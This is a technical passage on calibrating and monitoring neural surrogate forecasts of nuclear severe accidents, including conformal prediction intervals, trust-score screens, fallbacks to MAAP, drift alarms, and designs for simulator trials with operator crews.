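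Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value lies inside the stated interval. Developers measure it on scenarios they did not use to train the model or set the interval's width. As in tests of accuracy, they should count scenarios rather than time steps. With 550 test scenarios, the measured coverage of an interval with 95% true coverage has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

Coverage alone is easy to achieve with very wide intervals, so developers also have to report width. The Winkler score combines the two. For an interval that should miss in a fraction α of cases, it is

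width + (2/α) × distance by which the interval misses.

A 90% interval that is 100 K wide and misses the true value by 10 K scores 100 + 20 × 10 = 300. An interval twice as wide that contains the true value scores 200, which is better. Greenbury and colleagues used this score to choose which version of each CRPS-trained network to keep, because in some runs coverage got worse while the training score on held-out data was still improving.

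A forecast can also have good coverage and still be inaccurate. Greenbury and colleagues trained a network conventionally and switched off random parts of it in each run to create a spread. On simulated chemical patterns, its one-step error was about ten times that of the CRPS-trained network, but its coverage was off target by only 6 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for the CRPS-trained network.

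Another common test divides the spread by the size of the error, and the ideal ratio is 1. The test can be misleading because it compares averages. In a simulation of rising smoke, the CRPS-trained network had a ratio of 1.16 for forecasts of a few steps, which suggests slightly too much spread. But its intervals contained the true value too rarely.

Developers need to check coverage separately at each lead time, which is how far ahead the surrogate is predicting. Greenbury and colleagues fed each surrogate's predictions back into it for 100 steps and measured the coverage of the 90% intervals.

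| Coverage of 90% intervals before calibration | CRPS-trained | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 100 steps, range across the four systems | 43% to 87% | 34% to 65% |
| Smoke, first step | 73% | 60% |
| Smoke, last step | 37% | 19% |

Both methods were overconfident from the start on the smoke simulation and became much more overconfident as the rollout went on. A crew that trusted their intervals would be most misled about the later part of the forecast.

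### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction corrects the width of an interval with errors from held-out cases. It works with any surrogate and any estimate of spread:

1. Train the surrogate and freeze it.
2. Set aside n calibration scenarios that played no part in training or in any choice of design.
3. Give each one a score for how wrong the surrogate was. The simplest score is the absolute error |y − ŷ|. Dividing it by the predicted spread σ makes the final intervals wider where the surrogate is less certain.
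4. Choose the miss rate α, sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the limit q, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For a new case, report ŷ ± q, or ŷ ± qσ if the scores were divided by σ.

Suppose developers calibrate peak-temperature forecasts with 550 MAAP runs, half the number in the study's test set, and want 95% coverage. Then k = 551 × 0.95 = 523.45, which rounds up to 524, so the limit is the 524th smallest score. If that score were 85 K (an invented figure), a forecast peak of 1,450 K would have an interval of 1,365 to 1,535 K.

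The method works because a new accident from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 551 scores. The chance that it ranks among the lowest 524 is therefore 524/551, or 95.1%. This argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. It holds even if the surrogate is inaccurate, but the intervals will then be wide.

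The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (Stent and Boullé, 2026) shows that the coverage for a single set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution if the cases are independent and no two scores tie. For n = 550 and k = 524, the mean coverage is 95.1% and the standard deviation is about 0.9 percentage points. About 43% of calibration sets would give coverage below 95%, but few would give less than 93%. Developers who want to be 95% confident of reaching 95% coverage with their own set should use the 532nd smallest score instead of the 524th.

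A crew deciding when to line up injection mainly needs protection against late forecasts. Developers can provide this by scoring each calibration scenario by how many minutes late the surrogate placed the crossing, with early forecasts counting as negative and missed crossings as infinitely late. If the resulting limit on lateness is 18 minutes, the display can subtract 18 minutes from each forecast time. To keep late crossings to one in a thousand on average, developers need at least 999 scenarios, because with fewer the conformal formula gives no finite limit. To be 95% confident that the limit from their own calibration set achieves that rate, they need 2,995, the same number as for a test with no failures, so conformal prediction doesn't reduce the evidence needed for rare failures.

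When each simulation takes a lot of computing time, developers may not be able to set aside hundreds of runs for calibration. In *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with surrogates for the airflow around cars. They trained several copies of the surrogate, leaving a different part of the data out of each, and computed each car's calibration score with a copy that had not trained on that car. This reduced the standard deviation of coverage for drag from 10.4 to 3.1 percentage points. The usual coverage guarantee no longer applies exactly, because the scores come from the copies rather than the final surrogate. Developers of a MAAP surrogate would do better to run MAAP more times instead.

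### How calibration changed the 100-step forecasts

Greenbury and colleagues applied split conformal prediction to their rollouts, with a separate limit for every variable, grid point and step. After calibration on about 100 simulations, the 90% intervals covered 90% to 92% of true values in three of the four systems. In the fourth, the chemical patterns, they covered 98% to 99%, probably because the 24 test simulations included no difficult cases. When the team calibrated on between 9 and 100 simulations and tested on about 50 new ones, average coverage stayed between 87% and 96%.

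Calibration achieved this by making most of the intervals much wider.

| System | Typical widening, CRPS-trained | Typical widening, flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fluid flow | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Rising smoke | 2.9 times | 6.7 times |
| Ultracold gas | 3.4 times | 5.9 times |
| Chemical patterns | 18 times | 8.4 times |

For the gas and the chemical patterns, between 2% and 8% of the calibrated intervals were wider than the full range of the true field, so they gave the user almost no information. The number of calibration simulations affected the width much more than the coverage. With only nine simulations, the limit for a 90% interval has to be the largest score. The Winkler score for the chemical patterns was 8 to 24 times worse with nine simulations than with the full calibration set.

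### Covering a whole forecast

A 95% interval at each step does not give a 95% chance that the true temperature stays inside the band for the whole forecast. If misses at different steps were independent, the temperature would almost certainly leave the band at some point in a 279-step forecast. In practice, misses cluster in the same accidents, so the chance of staying inside lies somewhere between almost zero and 95%. A crew reading a crossing time off the band would take the earliest plausible crossing from where the upper edge reaches 1,477 K, and the latest from where the lower edge does. Those two times are reliable only if the true temperature stays inside the band throughout.

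The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed miss rate among the steps. Splitting 5% over 279 steps lets the interval at each step miss in only one case in 5,580. Calibrating such an interval takes at least 5,579 scenarios, and with that minimum, the limit at each step is the largest error found there. Covering all ten variables as well would take 55,799. A six-hour forecast of one variable has 24 steps and needs only 479, so the 550 scenarios would be enough.

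Alternatively, developers can give each scenario a single score, its largest scaled error at any step:

S = max over t of |y(t) − ŷ(t)| / σ(t).

The limit is again the 524th smallest of 550 scores, and the band ŷ(t) ± qσ(t) contains the whole forecast in at least 95% of new cases on average. This band is wider than one meant to cover a single step. If the scaled errors were normally distributed and independent from step to step, the limit would be about 3.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for a single step. It would be lower in a real rollout, where errors at neighbouring steps are similar.

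The choice of σ(t) matters most at the start of the forecast. If σ(t) is the same at every step, the large errors late in the rollout set the width of the whole band, including the first hour. The MAAP surrogate's average error rose about 50-fold over the rollout, so a constant σ(t) would make its band far too wide early on. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses a method by Cleaveland and colleagues that chooses the scaling for each step to make the limit as small as possible. Developers should choose the scaling on separate scenarios, because the guarantee assumes that the scoring rule was fixed before calibration.

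Stent and Boullé offer a compromise for forecasts of whole fields. They score each case by the error that, say, 95% of its points stay below. A new case then has at least a 95% chance of having at least 95% of its points inside the band. Pooling the points from all cases gives a weaker guarantee, because average coverage can be high even if a few cases have most of their points outside the band. For a 279-step forecast, the compromise would allow up to 13 steps outside the band. If consecutive, those steps would span more than three hours, and they could include the moment of crossing.

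### Carrying a one-step interval forward

Developers can also calibrate the error of a single step and work out how it accumulates. Ma and colleagues do this with reachable sets, widening them by the conformal interval at each step. They used this method to check learned controllers for tasks such as keeping a car in its lane and flying a drone. The one-step limit replaces the proven ε in the last section, so the result holds with a stated probability rather than with certainty.

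In *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026) use the growth factor instead. They replace ε in the bound for rolling forecasts with q, the conformal limit on the one-step error, and use the resulting bound after k steps as the half-width of the band. If the one-step error exceeds q with a probability of at most α at each step, the whole forecast stays inside the band with a probability of at least 1 − kα. They compared this method with several others over five steps on a small artificial system with random disturbances.

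| Method | Result over five steps |
|---|---|
| Reuse the one-step limit at every step | Narrowest band, but coverage fell rapidly |
| Calibrate each step separately | High coverage at each step, but a wide band and no guarantee for the whole forecast |
| Calibrate the largest error | Guarantee for the whole forecast, but a very wide band, especially at the early steps |
| Update the width from recent errors | Adapted during use, so the final widths were not known in advance |
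| Carry the one-step limit forward | Guarantee for the whole forecast, with a narrower band than the largest-error method |

Five steps are too few to show which method suits a long rollout. Even with a growth factor of 1, the band after 279 steps would be 279 times as wide as the one-step interval. Calibrating on whole rollouts would probably give a much narrower band, because it uses the errors that occur rather than the worst that could accumulate. The one-step method would also again need 5,579 independent calibration examples to keep the total miss rate at 5% over 279 steps, although each example would be a single step.

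The guarantee also assumes that the system has settled into a long-run distribution of states that no longer changes. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues draw their calibration states from that distribution. When they drew calibration states from other distributions, coverage during use could fall below the target. A plant with an overheating core does not meet this assumption, though one in steady operation might. For a MAAP surrogate, scoring whole accidents by their largest scaled error is therefore safer.

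### New accidents that differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees hold only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. Coverage, like the failure rate, depends on the mix of accidents, so it falls if difficult accidents are more common in reality than in the calibration set.

If developers know how the mix of cases will differ in use, they can correct for the difference by weighting the calibration scores, as in importance sampling, but they rarely know this for severe accidents. Other methods update the interval widths during use, but they need a steady supply of forecasts and outcomes, such as a weather service gets every day. A plant in its first severe accident has almost no such data.

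Even when the mix of accident types is right, the guarantee holds on average across accidents, not for each type. Greenbury and colleagues generated their chemical patterns from six settings in equal numbers. After calibration, the CRPS-trained network's 90% intervals covered 92% of new values overall, but only 69% for maze-like patterns and 100% for moving spots called gliders. These figures are rough because each pattern had only eight test simulations, but a gap this large would matter to anyone forecasting maze-like patterns.

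Developers can calibrate each accident type separately if they have enough runs of each, which for a 95% interval means at least 19. If the crew lowered the reactor pressure early in 5% of the 550 scenarios, that group would have about 27 runs, and its limit would be its largest score. The group's coverage would average 96%, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. Generating several hundred more runs of that type would take little effort compared with the other work. The crew also has to know which type of accident it is in, or the program may apply the wrong limit.

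### Forecasts that someone has selected

Filtering forecasts can break the coverage guarantee even when the accidents are representative. Suppose a program shows the crew only forecasts that pass a screen, such as a limit on ensemble disagreement or on distance from the training data. If the intervals miss in 5% of all cases and the screen accepts 20% of cases, all the misses could in principle be among the accepted forecasts, and their coverage would be only 75%. A good screen would remove most of the misses. But a screen that accepts only forecasts with a small spread could lower coverage, because those forecasts also have the narrowest intervals.

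Developers can correct this by putting the calibration cases through the same screen and using only the ones it accepts. If the screen accepts 440 of the 550, the limit is the 419th smallest of those 440 scores. They have to set the screen's threshold beforehand on other scenarios, or the accepted calibration cases will not be comparable with new ones.

Selection also occurs when a crew compares 343 plans and picks the one with the lowest forecast peak temperature, and that forecast will tend to be too low. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the plans would lead to the same peak and the surrogate's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 K. The lowest of the 343 forecasts would be about 29 K too low on average. A 95% interval of ±20 K around it would almost never contain the true peak, even though such intervals would contain it for 95% of the plans. Errors for different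 plans in the same accident are usually similar, which reduces the effect but does not necessarily remove it.

Developers can account for this by including the surrogate's choice of plan in the calibration. For each calibration accident, they let the surrogate compare all 343 plans, run MAAP only on the plan it picks, and score the forecast for that plan, so 550 accidents still need only 550 MAAP runs. The resulting interval applies to the plan the surrogate recommends and may not have the stated coverage if the crew chooses a different one.

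## Checking each forecast in use and falling back

Calibrated intervals are reliable only for accidents like those in the calibration set, and a crew cannot know in advance whether its own accident will be similar enough. A runtime monitor checks, while the surrogate is in use, whether the crew may trust each forecast. If the monitor rejects a forecast, the crew needs a fallback, such as running the full simulator or following the written procedure.

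### From plant readings to the crew's display

A complete runtime procedure has five steps:

1. Check the inputs. The program compares each reading with its physical range, its own recent values and related sensors. It also checks that the accident type, the equipment states and the planned actions lie inside the operating envelope.
2. Run the forecast as far ahead as the decision requires.
3. Compute a trust score, a number that tends to be worse when the forecast is wrong.
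4. Show the forecast if the score passes a threshold that developers fixed beforehand. Otherwise, withhold it and start the fallback.
5. Compare the forecast with measurements as they arrive, and withdraw it if they diverge.

The checks catch different problems. If the core-exit sensor sticks at 620 K, the surrogate may forecast an ordinary, mild accident, and a trust score computed from that forecast may look fine. Step 1 can catch the fault because the reading has stayed constant for an hour while the coolant-loop temperatures rose. If a pump fails two hours after the forecast, only step 5 can reveal the problem, because the inputs and the score were both fine when the program made the forecast.

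### What a trust score can measure

A trust score has to rely on indirect signs of error, because measuring the error itself would require the simulator's output. Each of the usual scores uses a different sign.

| Score | What the program computes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to training data | How far the forecast states lie from those in the training runs | A wrong forecast that resembles some other training accident |
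| Ensemble disagreement | The spread among several networks' forecasts | Errors that all the networks share |
| Step consistency | The difference between one long step and two half-length steps | Errors that both routes share |
| Conservation check | Whether the forecast creates or loses water or energy | A physically possible forecast of the wrong accident |
| Equation residual | How far the forecast is from satisfying the governing equations | Errors in the starting state |

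*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) compares the first two scores in a simulation where a network replaces a slow solver in individual cells. Ensemble disagreement had an AUC of 0.96, and distance to the training data had 0.91. The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Ensemble disagreement also kept the simulation stable for longer, at 1,365 steps instead of 1,038. But it sent 94% of the cells to the solver, and no monitor in the study made the simulation faster than the solver alone. More accurate networks did not fix this, because the share of rejected cells depended on how much of the simulation had left the training data. Developers whose monitor rejects too many forecasts should therefore check the coverage of their training data before they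 work on accuracy.

In chemistry tests, Janssen and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement works much better for some network designs than for others. They suggest choosing the disagreement threshold based on either the share of large errors to catch or the number of times the user can run the solver.

*Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) describes the step-consistency score, which needs neither an ensemble nor the governing equations. In one setting, the program sends the quarter of trajectories with the most disagreement to the solver. This limits the overall speed-up to about fourfold, however fast the surrogate is. The score needs a network that can take steps of different lengths, whereas Jeong and colleagues trained a separate network for each step length.

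A conservation check might reject any forecast in which the reactor's water level rises while no water is being injected. This would catch some errors, but it could also reject correct forecasts, because the level can rise when falling pressure makes the water boil and swell. A proper water balance needs flow rates and leak sizes, which are not among the MAAP surrogate's ten forecast variables.

The equation residual is more closely related to the error, but it too can become less informative in unfamiliar conditions. *NeuroForge* (2026) reports tests on airflow around wing sections in conditions outside the training range. The correlation between residual and error was only 0.31 for a plain surrogate but 0.75 for a version with an added correction stage, with three training runs behind each figure.

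### The distance screen in the MAAP study

Jeong and colleagues chose distance to the training data as their score. They took about 2.87 million plant states from the 9,900 scenarios they had used for development, and computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the ten continuous variables. The Mahalanobis distance of a forecast state z is

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁺ (z − μ)],

where Σ⁺ is the inverse of Σ, or its closest equivalent if Σ has none. For a single variable, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several variables, it also accounts for how they normally move together. Suppose the pressures in the primary system and the pressuriser have a correlation of 0.95 (an invented figure). If both are one standard deviation above their means, D is 1.0. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, D is 6.3, although neither value is unusual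 by itself.

The score for a whole forecast is the average distance over its T steps:

d = (1/T) Σ D(ŷ(t)).

The program computes d from the surrogate's own forecast, so it doesn't need a MAAP run for comparison. The distance calculation excludes the on/off signals.

To set the threshold, the team split its 1,100 test scenarios in half. It computed d for every forecast in the first half and took the 40th percentile, which was 2.2484 for the reference model. In the second half, the screen accepted forecasts whose d was below this value and sent the rest to MAAP.

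| Reference model | All 550 | Accepted (202) | Sent to MAAP (348) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² below 0 | 18 (3.3%) | 0 | 18 (5.2%) |
| Broke a temperature criterion | 117 (21.3%) | 26 (12.9%) | 91 (26.1%) |

The screen accepted 202 forecasts and rejected all 18 with an R² below 0. A random selection of 202 would have had about a one in 4,500 chance of avoiding all 18, so the distance helps identify this kind of failure. Its AUC over all 1,100 scenarios was 0.895. In the three other training runs, the screen accepted 199 to 205 forecasts, none with an R² below 0.

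With no failures in 202 accepted forecasts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for such forecasts is 1.47%. Jeong and colleagues call this bound nominal because they chose the 40% level on the same scenarios. They compared several rules and chose this one because only it accepted no failures in any of the four training runs while keeping a stable threshold, which makes the absence of failures weaker evidence. Two looser thresholds, based on distances in the training data, accepted five to eight failures per run. A statistical procedure called learn-then-test accepted between 37.8% and 90.0% of scenarios, depending on the run.

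The threshold of 2.25 is also strict. By construction, the training states have a root-mean-square distance of √10, or about 3.2, from their own mean, so the threshold rejects many forecasts that lie well within the training data. Of the 348 forecasts that went to MAAP, 330 had an R² of 0 or more.

### What the screen misses

Accepted forecasts could still be wrong about the core-exit temperature. Across the four training runs, 26, 11, 8 and 26 accepted forecasts failed at least one of the criteria for peak temperature and crossing time, an average of 8.8%. For the reference model, 23 of the 26 had a peak temperature more than 100 K from MAAP's. The AUC for these violations was 0.579, little better than guessing. No accepted forecast missed a crossing of 1,477 K, but about 200 forecasts per model are far too few to show that misses are rarer than one in a thousand.

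One reason is that the score averages ten variables over almost 70 hours, while the criteria depend on one temperature at a few critical moments. Suppose a forecast has a distance of 2.0 at most steps but jumps to 10 for two hours. Its average is 2.23, so it passes the screen. If the crew needs only the first six hours, those 24 steps make up less than 9% of the score.

A wrong forecast can also look normal. The team tried another score, the share of values outside the 1st to 99th percentile range of the training data. The score's correlation with error was 0.57 for the conventionally trained network when they computed it from MAAP's trajectories, but −0.15 for the reference model when they computed it from that model's own forecasts. These results come from different networks, but they are consistent with the surrogate mistakenly forecasting a more ordinary accident when given an unusual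 one.

The Mahalanobis distance also treats the training data as a single cloud around one average state. Accidents pass through distinct phases, so a state near that average may be one no accident reaches. For the conventionally trained network, the distance to the nearest training states correlated more strongly with the error than the Mahalanobis distance did (0.79 versus 0.70). However, the team computed both distances from the true MAAP trajectories, which a crew would not have.

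The score is available only after the rollout is complete, so the screen cannot stop or correct a forecast that is going wrong. Getting the score does not require waiting for 72 hours of the accident to pass, only for the computation to finish. In an emergency, the program would also have to assume a timeline of equipment and actions, and a forecast based on wrong assumptions could still score well.

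When MAAP's results replaced the rejected forecasts, the peak temperature was within 100 K of MAAP's in 97% of scenarios on average. That figure includes the roughly 63% of scenarios where the forecast was rejected, so MAAP's result was being compared with itself.

However fast the surrogate is, the screen also saves only limited time, because the plans it doesn't reject still need MAAP. Cutting the MAAP runs from 550 to 348 makes the whole job at most 1.6 times as fast. If the screen rejected the same share of a crew's 343 plans, about 217 would still need MAAP. At the ten minutes per run assumed earlier, fifty computers would take 50 minutes to run those, compared with 70 minutes for all 343. Jeong and colleagues did not measure how much time the screen saved.

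They conclude that the surrogate is best suited to offline work, namely screening accident scenarios, studying sensitivities and making a first comparison of guideline strategies. The screen then picks out cases for a full MAAP run. They rule out using the surrogate to support real-time decisions, set safety margins or justify guideline decisions. They describe the distance as a diagnostic rather than a safety gate. The results support this, since one in eight of the reference model's accepted forecasts broke a temperature criterion. An analyst has time to find such errors by rerunning a sample in MAAP, but a crew may not have time to do so.

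### Correcting a forecast while it runs

Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, check the forecast at every step and repair it along the way. Their surrogates forecast fields such as temperature or fluid velocity, whose governing equations are known. The program can therefore compute the residual r(t) at each step and divide its size by that of the solution u(t), which gives r̂(t) = ‖r(t)‖/‖u(t)‖. It then keeps a running average:

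η(t) = a r̂(t) + (1 − a) η(t − 1).

The smoothing constant a is small, between 0.001 and 0.1 in the tests. When a is 0.1, the residual from ten steps ago still has 35% of the weight of the latest one. Averaging helps because the latest residual reflects only the newest error, while the forecast also contains earlier errors. In one example, the running average had a correlation of 0.997 with the true error, compared with 0.910 for r̂ alone and 0.744 for the unscaled residual.

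When η(t) exceeds a threshold, a numerical solver takes over for a fixed number of steps, such as ten, and then hands back to the surrogate. The threshold is

θ(t) = u₀ e^(−u₀) e^(−γt),

where u₀ is the largest absolute value in the starting field and γ sets how quickly the threshold falls. Roy and colleagues lower it over time because the solutions in their tests fade, and with a fixed threshold the solver stepped in too late. The formula needs care in other applications because it depends on the units of u. A u₀ of 1 gives a starting threshold of 0.37, while a u₀ of 5 gives 0.03.

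The table covers the six test equations. Burgers' equation is a simplified model of fluid flow, and the Allen–Cahn and Cahn–Hilliard equations describe how materials separate into phases. The times are for one test case each, and the last column gives the range over four values of γ from 1 to 20.

| Equation | Surrogate's average error | Solver alone | Surrogate alone | ANCHOR | Reduction in peak error |
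|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers', one dimension | 1.8% | 0.15 s | 0.05 s | 0.22 s | 35–76% |
| Burgers', two dimensions | 13.0% | 7.9 s | 0.14 s | 4.8 s | 80–90% |
| Allen–Cahn | 16.2% | 3.2 s | 0.08 s | 1.0 s | 13–57% |
| Cahn–Hilliard | 5.8% | 12.4 s | 0.38 s | 8.9 s | 86–98% |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | 6.4% | 1,488 s | 0.90 s | 817 s | 67–91% |
| Heat conduction | 6.6% | 2.7 s | 0.18 s | 1.1 s | 27–59% |

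ANCHOR reduced the peak error in every case but lost most of the surrogate's speed. It was slower than the solver alone on the simplest equation and 1.4 to 3.1 times as fast on the others. The Navier–Stokes forecast took almost 14 minutes with ANCHOR, compared with 25 minutes for the solver alone and under a second for the surrogate alone.

Roy and colleagues restrict the method to dissipative systems, where the solution fades over time, as when heat spreads out and escapes. They leave chaotic and wave-like systems to later work. In their analysis of one-dimensional heat conduction, errors fade at a rate λ, as in the contracting systems described earlier, and the total error settles at about η/λ.

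Even in that example, the solver can't repair every error in the state it starts from. If the surrogate has lost 2% of the total heat, the solver conserves what is left and the 2% stays missing. The effect of the corrections also depends on the surrogate's design. They kept errors bounded only for networks that learn the rate of change and use a numerical method to step forward. For networks that predict the next state directly, as the MAAP surrogate does, the corrections reduced the error without bounding it.

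Developers therefore could not apply ANCHOR to the MAAP surrogate as it stands. They also could not compute the residual from the surrogate's ten variables, and an overheating core may not be dissipative in the sense ANCHOR requires.

### When the full code is too slow

A monitor helps a crew only if the crew has something better to use in the time available. The earlier example left 75 minutes to spare, enough for a ten-minute MAAP run. But the 75 minutes came from the surrogate's forecast, so the crew can't rely on that figure if the monitor has rejected the forecast. The procedure therefore needs a time limit that doesn't come from the surrogate. For example, if the crew has neither an accepted forecast nor a MAAP result within ten minutes, it follows the written guidelines.

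Several fallbacks are possible, and a crew could use more than one.

| Fallback | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MAAP run of the preferred plan | Minutes | Covers one plan and needs a full starting state |
| Closest stored MAAP run | Seconds | The stored accident differs from the real one |
| Simple heat balance | Seconds to minutes | Leaves out most of the physics |
| Written guidelines | None | Give no forecast |

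A MAAP run that starts in the middle of an accident needs quantities that no sensor measures, such as the damage inside the core. One solution is to keep a MAAP run going alongside the real accident, update it with the actual equipment states, and branch off from it to test plans. The MAAP Accident Response System, described earlier, tracked accidents in a similar way. The crew can also start a run of its preferred plan without waiting for the monitor to reject the surrogate's forecast.

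A heat balance estimates how long the water above the fuel will last. If the fuel produces heat Q, each kilogram of water absorbs h as it boils away, and the system leaks at a rate q, then a mass m of water lasts

t = m / (Q/h + q).

For illustration, with 60 tonnes of water, 25 MW of heat, 1.5 MJ per kilogram and no leak, t is 60 minutes. A leak of 10 kilograms per second reduces it to about 38 minutes. This estimate is crude, but the crew can check it by hand, and it does not depend on the surrogate's training data.

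The fallback has to handle many rejections at once. The MAAP study's 63% is an average over different accidents. In an unusual accident, the monitor might reject the forecasts for all 343 plans, which would overload computers sized for the average. The crew therefore has to be able to manage without any forecast.

MAAP is also the wrong fallback when the surrogate reproduces it well but both disagree with the plant, because another MAAP run will repeat the error. The crew then needs the guidelines or an independent estimate.

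### Setting alarms for drift

To find such disagreements, the program compares each new measurement with the forecast for that time. Let

e(t) = (measured value − forecast value) / σ,

where σ is the usual size of the error that far ahead. The simplest alarm sounds when e exceeds 3, but a small, steady error could escape it for hours. A cumulative sum, a standard method in industrial quality control, adds up such errors:

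S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + e(t) − k).

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, often 0.5, stops ordinary noise from building up in S. If k is 0.5, h is 5 and the core-exit temperature runs 1.5σ above the forecast at every reading, the simple alarm never sounds. But S rises by 1 each time and exceeds h at the sixth reading, or after 90 minutes with readings every 15 minutes.

The table gives approximate average times for one variable and one direction of error, assuming independent, normally distributed errors and a reading every 15 minutes.

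| Alarm rule | Between false alarms | To detect a steady error of 1σ |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 3σ | 8 days | 11 hours |
| Cumulative sum, h = 5 | 10 days | 2.6 hours |
| Cumulative sum, h = 8 | 200 days | 4.1 hours |

Ten variables with an alarm in each direction make twenty alarms. With h at 5, a false alarm would occur about every 12 hours, or six times in a 72-hour accident, and the crew might start ignoring them. With h at 8, one would occur about every ten days. Developers could set h lower for errors in the unsafe direction, such as a core hotter than forecast, and higher for the rest.

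Real forecast errors are not independent, because a forecast that is too low now will probably still be too low in 15 minutes, so false alarms would be more frequent than in the table. Developers can set h more reliably by replaying held-out MAAP runs with added sensor noise and counting how often the alarm sounds while the forecast is still within tolerance. They also need evidence from a real plant, and Purdue's research reactor would be a suitable place to collect some. Theos and colleagues list anomaly detection among the uses of their twin still to be evaluated.

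An alarm doesn't identify its cause, which could be a faulty sensor, an equipment failure the forecast didn't include, or an error in the surrogate or MAAP. The program should withdraw the forecast, repeat the input checks and restart from the current readings. If the alarm soon sounds again, the crew should stop using the surrogate for that accident.

A surrogate for severe accidents may also go unused for years, leaving no forecasts to compare with measurements. In that time, the plant's owner may replace pumps, change the pressure at which the containment spray starts or adopt a new version of MAAP. After each change, the owner can run a fixed set of scenarios through the updated MAAP model and compare the results with the surrogate's forecasts. If the surrogate now fails more often than the requirement allows, it needs to be retrained and validated again before the crew may use it.

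## Trials with operators and parallel running

A runtime monitor can keep a doubtful forecast off the display, but it cannot control how a crew uses the forecasts that pass. A crew might follow a wrong forecast, ignore a correct one, or lose time waiting for one that never appears. Tests of the surrogate alone cannot measure any of this, so developers also have to test it with the people who will use it.

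### Why accuracy tests are not enough

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged which patients were heading for a medical emergency. Each participant assessed ten patients and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. They always saw the vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI prediction, notes pointing out the relevant data, both, or neither.

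Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance got worse by more than 100%, which presumably means that participants worried more about the stable patients than about those in danger. Notes pointing out data had little effect, even when the data did not support the prediction. Nearly all the participants were students, and none were running a plant, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a reactor crew. But testing the algorithm alone would not have revealed these effects.

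A short calculation shows what a trial has to supply. Write a for the share of decisions a crew gets right with a correct forecast, b for the share with a wrong one, and c for the share with no surrogate at all. If a share w of the forecasts is wrong, a crew with the surrogate gets

(1 − w)a + wb

of its decisions right. This is better than c only if

w < (a − c)/(a − b).

With illustrative values of 95% for a, 40% for b and 80% for c, the surrogate helps if fewer than 27% of its forecasts are wrong. Accuracy tests measure only w, the share of wrong forecasts, and not a, b and c, which depend on people.

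Withheld forecasts matter too. The distance screen in the MAAP study rejected 63% of forecasts, and 13% of the accepted ones broke a temperature criterion. Suppose crews get 75% of decisions right after a rejection, slightly worse than with no surrogate, because they spent time waiting for the forecast. Overall, they would get

0.63 × 75% + 0.37 × (0.87 × 95% + 0.13 × 40%) = 79.8%

right, no better than the 80% they achieve without a surrogate. The average also treats all wrong decisions alike. If the wrong forecasts mostly lead crews to inject water too late, the surrogate would do harm even though the percentages match.

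### Designing a simulator trial

The participants should be the people who would make the decision. For lining up injection, that means the emergency director, the engineers who advise the director and a control-room crew. They work through simulated accidents under four conditions.

| Condition | What the crew sees | What the trial measures |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | Instruments and written guidelines only | How well the crew does without help |
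| Correct forecast | A crossing time within tolerance | How much the forecast helps, and how often the crew ignores it |
| Wrong forecast | A crossing time that is far too late, with an ordinary-looking interval | Whether the crew notices, how soon, and what it does |
| Withheld forecast | A message that no forecast is available | Whether the crew turns to the fallback in time |

Crews differ in skill, so each crew should go through all four conditions. They need a different accident each time, or they will remember what happened. If the developers rotate four accidents among the conditions and the number of crews is a multiple of four, each accident can appear equally often under each condition. A difference between conditions then can't come from one accident being easier than the others.

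Developers should take the incorrect forecasts they show operators from the surrogate's own test record, choosing ones that its monitor accepted, because invented errors may be far easier to spot than real ones. The trials should also include errors that come from MAAP, the accident simulation code used to train the surrogate. If MAAP also runs the simulated plant, the crew will never see an accident that MAAP gets wrong. Developers can create one by running the simulated plant with more decay heat than the surrogate's training runs assumed.

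A crew that gets a wrong forecast in every fourth accident will soon start checking everything. In real use, wrong forecasts should be rarer and crews less alert. Developers can better approximate these conditions by giving crews a run of correct forecasts in training, without telling them when a wrong one will come.

Before the trial, independent experts should write down which actions would be acceptable in each accident, and by when. Observers score the decision, the time the crew took, and whether anybody pointed out that the forecast disagreed with the instruments. They need to record detection separately from the decision, since a crew may notice a discrepancy and follow the forecast anyway. Crews over-rely on the forecast if they make worse decisions with a wrong forecast than with none. They under-rely on it if they reject correct forecasts and do no better than they would without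 them.

Licensed crews are scarce, so a trial of realistic size can expose serious over-reliance but can't show that over-reliance is rare. *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (2018) analyses how five licensed crews behaved in simulated situations that their procedures did not fully cover. The crews had no AI aid, but operators in a severe accident would face similar situations. If five crews all caught a wrong forecast, the 95% upper bound on the share of crews that would miss it would still be 45%. Giving each crew several wrong forecasts adds information, but one crew's responses are not independent of each other.

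Developers of a surrogate could first try out displays on engineering students, then test the best one or two with working licensed crews. The NRC did something similar in human-performance experiments that did not involve AI. After three baseline experiments, it set out to check whether the findings held for formerly licensed operators, using a full-scale analogue simulator and a smaller digital one.

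### Who took part in recent experiments

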